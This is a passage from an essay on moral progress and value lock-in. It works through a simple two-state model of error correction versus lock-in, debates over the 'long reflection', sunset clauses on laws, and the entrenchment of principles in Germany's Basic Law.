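The evidence that values have been improving may also be weaker than it looks. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that modern values shaped us, so we would probably see history as moving towards the truth wherever it had led. They also suggest explanations of the trend towards liberal values that give no reason to expect more progress. The trend may have been a single wave that could have gone differently, for example if Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal societies may have prospered because industrial economies suit them, in which case the trend may end when human labour loses its economic value. Or countries may have conformed to one another for the sake of peace and trade.

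This doubt is weaker where we can name the error that a change removed, as with Edward Jarvis's discovery about the 1840 census. But many changes that people call progress, such as the growth of individual freedom at the expense of family duty, were not based on any such discovery.

### A model with two states

A simple model helps separate the effects of durability from those of correction. Its numbers are illustrative and not based on history.

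Suppose a society answers a moral question either rightly or wrongly. It corrects a wrong answer at a rate of *a* per year and loses a right one at a rate of *b* per year. Lock-in, which makes the current answer permanent, occurs at a rate of *h* per year in both cases. If *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.0025, an error would last 100 years on average and a gain 400 without lock-in. If *h* = 0.01, lock-in would occur after 100 years on average.

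Let *W* be the chance that a society which starts with the wrong answer ends up permanently right, and *R* the same chance for a society which starts with the right answer. From a wrong start, either correction or lock-in happens first. Correction comes first with probability *a*/(*a* + *h*), and the society is then in the same position as one that started right. If lock-in comes first, it has lost its chance. So:

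- *W* = [*a*/(*a* + *h*)] × *R*

From a right start, either lock-in comes first and makes the right answer permanent, or the society loses its gain and is back at a wrong start. So:

- *R* = *h*/(*b* + *h*) + [*b*/(*b* + *h*)] × *W*

Putting the expression for *W* into the equation for *R*, and multiplying through by (*a* + *h*)(*b* + *h*), gives *R* × [(*a* + *h*)(*b* + *h*) − *ab*] = *h*(*a* + *h*). The square bracket simplifies to *h*(*a* + *b* + *h*), and therefore:

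- *R* = (*a* + *h*)/(*a* + *b* + *h*)
- *W* = *a*/(*a* + *b* + *h*)

| Case | *a* | *b* | *h* | Permanently right from a wrong start | Permanently right from a right start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 44% | 89% |
| Society never loses a gain | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 50% | 100% |
| All moral change is half as fast | 0.005 | 0.00125 | 0.01 | 31% | 92% |
| Society corrects errors twice as fast | 0.02 | 0.0025 | 0.01 | 62% | 92% |
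| Lock-in is ten times less likely each year | 0.01 | 0.0025 | 0.001 | 74% | 81% |

If moral gains are never lost, a society that starts right is completely safe, but one that starts wrong has only a 50 per cent chance of being right at lock-in, up from 44 per cent. Durability helps the second society less because it mainly needs to correct its error before lock-in, and it has no gain to keep until it does.

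Slowing all moral change protects existing gains, but it also lets errors last longer. A society that distrusted every new moral idea might slow change in this way, and it would do well on the questions it had already got right. If it corrected its errors faster instead, it would do better both on those questions and on the ones it had got wrong.

Delaying lock-in can lose right answers as well as gain them. Without lock-in, the society would spend *a*/(*a* + *b*) of its time with the right answer, which is 80 per cent with the starting numbers. If lock-in came very late, the society would therefore have about an 80 per cent chance of being right at that point, whether it started out right or wrong. If a society faces many such questions and already has more than 80 per cent of them right, locking in its values at once would preserve more right answers than waiting, but if it has fewer, it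 should wait. Nobody knows how many moral questions we have right, and a society that overrates itself will be tempted to lock in its values too early.

The model ignores that moral answers can be partly right, that some errors are far worse than others, and that one error can lead to another. It also leaves out that real rates change over time and that lock-in may be partial. The people who want lock-in may also be unusually likely to have bad values. If lock-in were twice as likely each year while the society was wrong, the chance that a society starting out wrong would lock in the right values would fall from 44 to 29 per cent. Most importantly, the formulas require us to know whether a society starts out right or wrong, which its own members can't check.

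### The ability to revise

If uncorrected errors are such a large part of the danger, the moral gain most worth keeping may be the ability to correct them. This fits the idea, shared by Schinkel and de Ruyter, that moral progress needs no end-state. Buchanan and Powell describe a human capacity for "open-ended normativity", the ability to reflect on the moral norms we follow and to revise or reject them. For example, this capacity allows a slaveholder's daughter to ask whether her father's moral code was wrong to permit slavery.

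MacAskill similarly writes that if lock-in is going to happen anyway, we should push for values that are open-minded and "morally exploratory" (quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, 2023). A reviewer of his book in Prospect agrees, and would rather protect broad dispositions, such as reason, reflection and empathy, than rely entirely on one political, sexual or religious morality.

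Protecting this ability probably requires fixing some values. People can't revise their morality together unless they can speak, publish, meet and change the law. Someone who thinks blasphemy is among the worst wrongs will reasonably see a permanent guarantee of free speech as a permanent victory for her opponents. Crooked Timber also complains that conscience is not high on MacAskill's list of concerns. A devout Catholic may not see her faith as a hypothesis to explore, and a state that pressed her to keep an open mind would be imposing a value on her. So it seems better to protect people's freedom to revise their values than to demand that they use it.

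Another question is whether people may revise the rule that protects revision. A majority that abolishes free speech may remove the means of discovering that this was a mistake, but if nobody can ever abolish it, the society has locked in at least one value. Free speech is an unusually good candidate for lock-in because people living under a guarantee of it can still argue that the guarantee is a mistake, whereas people living under a ban on criticism can't openly criticise the ban.

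Legal protection may not be enough to preserve the ability to revise values, because that is probably the moral gain most like playing the piano, which takes practice to keep up. It requires skill to listen to an opponent, spot a hidden assumption and turn a moral conclusion into a workable law. A parliament that had made no serious moral reform for a century might revise values badly even if it still had every power it needed.

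Evan Williams adds that a society needs material flexibility. If Americans concluded that they had to stop eating meat, half a million meat-processing workers would need new jobs and farmers would have to plant different crops. A society deep in debt might put off the change even after accepting that it was necessary. Williams therefore recommends saving for moral emergencies as countries stockpile supplies for military ones. He would also consider much more drastic measures if they made moral progress faster, such as giving up some privacy so that researchers could collect more data, and turning medicine away from the care of elderly and dying people. He admits that such measures might themselves need reversing later. That seems to be a strong reason not to adopt them, and neglecting dying people to speed up moral progress would itself be a moral error.

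### The long reflection

The most ambitious proposal for correcting errors before they become permanent is the long reflection, which Toby Ord and MacAskill have both promoted. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *The Precipice*, Ord thinks humanity should first make itself safe from existential risks and then work out what the best kind of future would be. In a Future of Life Institute interview about the book, he says we don't need to discover the fundamental nature of goodness now, only to avoid the futures that are clearly among the worst.

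*Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill describes the reflection. He imagines perhaps ten billion people spending ten thousand years debating what is valuable before anyone settles other stars. If civilisation might last a billion years, this would be like spending about seven hours of an eighty-year life. AI systems could supply arguments, but MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell them to find out what is right and then do it. In the two-state model, the long reflection is an attempt to bring *h* close to zero while raising *a*.

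Robin Hanson thinks a long reflection would be dangerous (*'Long reflection' is crazy bad idea*, Hanson 2021). His main argument, reproduced in the online discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, is that small local choices about work, family or technology often add up, within a few decades, to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take something like a world government, far more intrusive than one that only prevented nuclear war. He argues that people would grow used to a static world and come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever, causing the lock-in it was meant to prevent.

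A participant in the discussion replies that the reflection could allow changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those irreversible even in principle. Another answers that this is a matter of degree, since almost nothing short of extinction is irreversible if people are willing to devote enough resources to reversing it. That is true, but a rough distinction can still be useful. Building a motorway is hard to undo, but designing every child to share its parents' values would also remove the people who might want to undo it.

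Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, objects that humanity would have to make many of the most important decisions before it could start reflecting. Eliminating the risk of nuclear war might require a global government, and keeping people committed to a project of ten thousand years might require much longer lives. But the reflection is supposed to decide whether to have a global government or extend human life. Anyone who expected to gain by settling the galaxy first would also have a motive to break the agreement to wait, and stopping them might take an authoritarian state. Finally, the philosophers of the long reflection would owe their position to their society and might defend its injustices, as Aristotle defended slavery.

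Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, makes a more general objection to relying on our descendants' judgement. If wise and modest people control the future, they can correct our mistakes, but most of the danger will already have passed. The worst futures are those in which such people are not in charge, and keeping options open does little good if the wrong descendants choose among them.

Another problem is authority. Schliesser complains that MacAskill and his movement claim to act as humanity's legislators without anyone's consent. The long reflection partly answers this, because it is meant to leave the final decisions to everyone. But somebody would still have to decide when it began and ended, and what people could do in the meantime.

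These objections make a worldwide pause of ten thousand years look unrealistic and possibly harmful, but they have less force against a pause of ten or twenty years before a particular decision, such as who may own other star systems. MacAskill now uses a broader idea. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) recommends aiming for a state of society from which people could steer towards a very good future, even if they don't yet know what that future is. The long reflection is one version of this. MacAskill's provisional list of what such a society needs includes keeping many futures possible and having enough stability that nobody can easily overturn its arrangements. These aims will sometimes conflict, since arrangements that stable are themselves entrenched.

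### Would people come to agree?

The long reflection would be of limited use if people thought for thousands of years and then disagreed as much as ever, or agreed on something false. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people would reach the correct moral view and want to act on it, even in fairly good conditions. They accept that people with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good. But these things are useful for almost any purpose, so people can value them without agreeing about what ultimately matters. Someone who values pleasure above all and someone who values people getting what they want would both fund a malaria vaccine, but they might choose very different lives for people if they had far more power to shape them.

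People have also done little moral reflection so far, so they may agree now only because their views have not had time to diverge. Two walkers who start at the same place and each go ten metres will still be close together whatever directions they choose, but after a hundred miles they could be very far apart. Some present agreement may come from pressure rather than reflection. The Mormon church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under heavy pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

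MacAskill and Moorhouse then argue that if there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, the correct view may strike most people as strange or even alien. People might learn it and not care, or avoid learning it because they suspect it would demand too much. If there are no such truths, people with different starting points have little reason to reach the same moral views. Even two people who agree that only pleasure matters might disagree about which experiences are best.

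The walkers have nothing to guide them. If both were following the same river, they could walk a hundred miles and stay together. Facts and good arguments may sometimes guide people in the same direction, as when both sides of a dispute learn that a census was wrong. But we don't know how many moral questions this applies to.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also set a very high standard. They ask whether humanity would achieve most of the value it could, which may require agreement on many fine details. Avoiding moral catastrophes requires much less agreement. People who will never agree on what makes a perfect life may still agree, after some thought, that it is wrong to keep animals in cages where they can't turn round.

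They are more hopeful about bargaining between people who continue to disagree. If most people cared little about the welfare of digital minds and a minority cared a great deal, the minority could offer something in return for better treatment. It therefore matters how widely power is spread, because if only a few people have it, there may be nobody among them to bargain for the correct view. A majority could also ban things that only a minority values, and bargaining invites threats. For example, someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless those who do care give in. On balance, these arguments made MacAskill somewhat less pessimistic. In 2022 he thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 per cent of what it could be, and he now puts it at 5 to 10 per cent.

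### Commitments with an end date

A more modest way to keep options open is to give commitments an end date. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people renew them. He cites a letter in which Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after nineteen years, because the earth belongs to the living. His modern example is Intelsat, the first global satellite network. Its founding countries began with interim agreements, which reluctant countries found easier to join because the terms weren't final.

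Evan Williams likewise recommends clauses that end a policy automatically unless people who have lived under it choose to keep it. He criticises the Eighteenth Amendment, which wrote a ban on alcohol into the US Constitution instead of giving Congress the power to ban it. As a result, ending Prohibition took far more than a majority, even after people had seen its results.

An end date can limit the damage when people entrench something wicked. *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* reports that MacAskill compares his ideal to the US Constitutional Convention, which locked in a process of deliberation rather than a particular outcome. But the Convention locked in some outcomes too. Its delegates barred Congress from prohibiting the import of slaves before 1808 and ruled out amending that clause until then. Congress banned the trade from 1 January 1808, the first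 day it could. Without the end date, opponents would have needed a constitutional amendment to ban it.

But an end date can remove gains as well as mistakes, including guarantees that may go unenforced for decades before reformers can use them. Under Jefferson's rule, the Fifteenth Amendment, which protected Black men's right to vote, would have expired in 1889 unless Congress and the states renewed it, and Southern states would have fought renewal. They evaded the amendment for generations, but because it remained in force, Congress had the authority to pass the Voting Rights Act in 1965.

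### Putting a few things beyond change

Germany entrenched some of its gains permanently. Parliament can amend most of the Basic Law, the constitution of 1949, if two-thirds of each chamber agree. But Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. It also protects the country's division into federal states. Parliament has amended the rest of the Basic Law more than sixty times.

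The Basic Law was written with 1933 in mind. In March of that year the Reichstag gave Hitler's government the power to make laws by itself, even laws that departed from the constitution. The vote met the two-thirds majority that the constitution required for amendments, although the government had arrested the Communist deputies and stormtroopers were in the hall. It would be hard to claim that preserving this option served open-mindedness, since the government then closed off most ways of correcting its errors.

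The best case for locking something in is that some losses are hard to reverse. A society can often win back a particular right, but if it loses its elections, courts and free press, it may be unable to recover anything until the regime falls. Even if the gain will return one day, that doesn't help the people who suffer in the meantime. A guarantee can also make other changes easier. Members of a religious minority may accept losing an election more calmly if they know that the winners can't take away their citizenship.

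There are also reasons to be cautious. Somebody still has to interpret an entrenched principle. In 1975 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law allowing abortion in the first twelve weeks of pregnancy, partly because it held that the guarantee of human dignity covered the unborn. Some people regard that judgment as a great moral achievement and others as a serious wrong, but probably few of those who agreed in 1949 that dignity was inviolable thought they were settling the question of abortion. The Corwin Amendment shows that people who try to put something beyond change may be defending an atrocity. An entrenched clause also depends on people to enforce it, and Article 79(3) would not by itself have kept the stormtroopers out of the hall in 1933.

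A constitution's weakness can also be an advantage. Under Article 146, the Basic Law lapses if the German people freely adopt a new constitution, though lawyers disagree about whether they could then drop the principles protected by Article 79(3). If those principles turned out to contain a terrible mistake, Germans could argue about it openly, elect people who agreed with them and, as a last resort, replace the constitution. Machines that enforced the same text forever would remove that last resort. So someone can consistently support Article 79(3) and oppose value lock-in, even of the same values.
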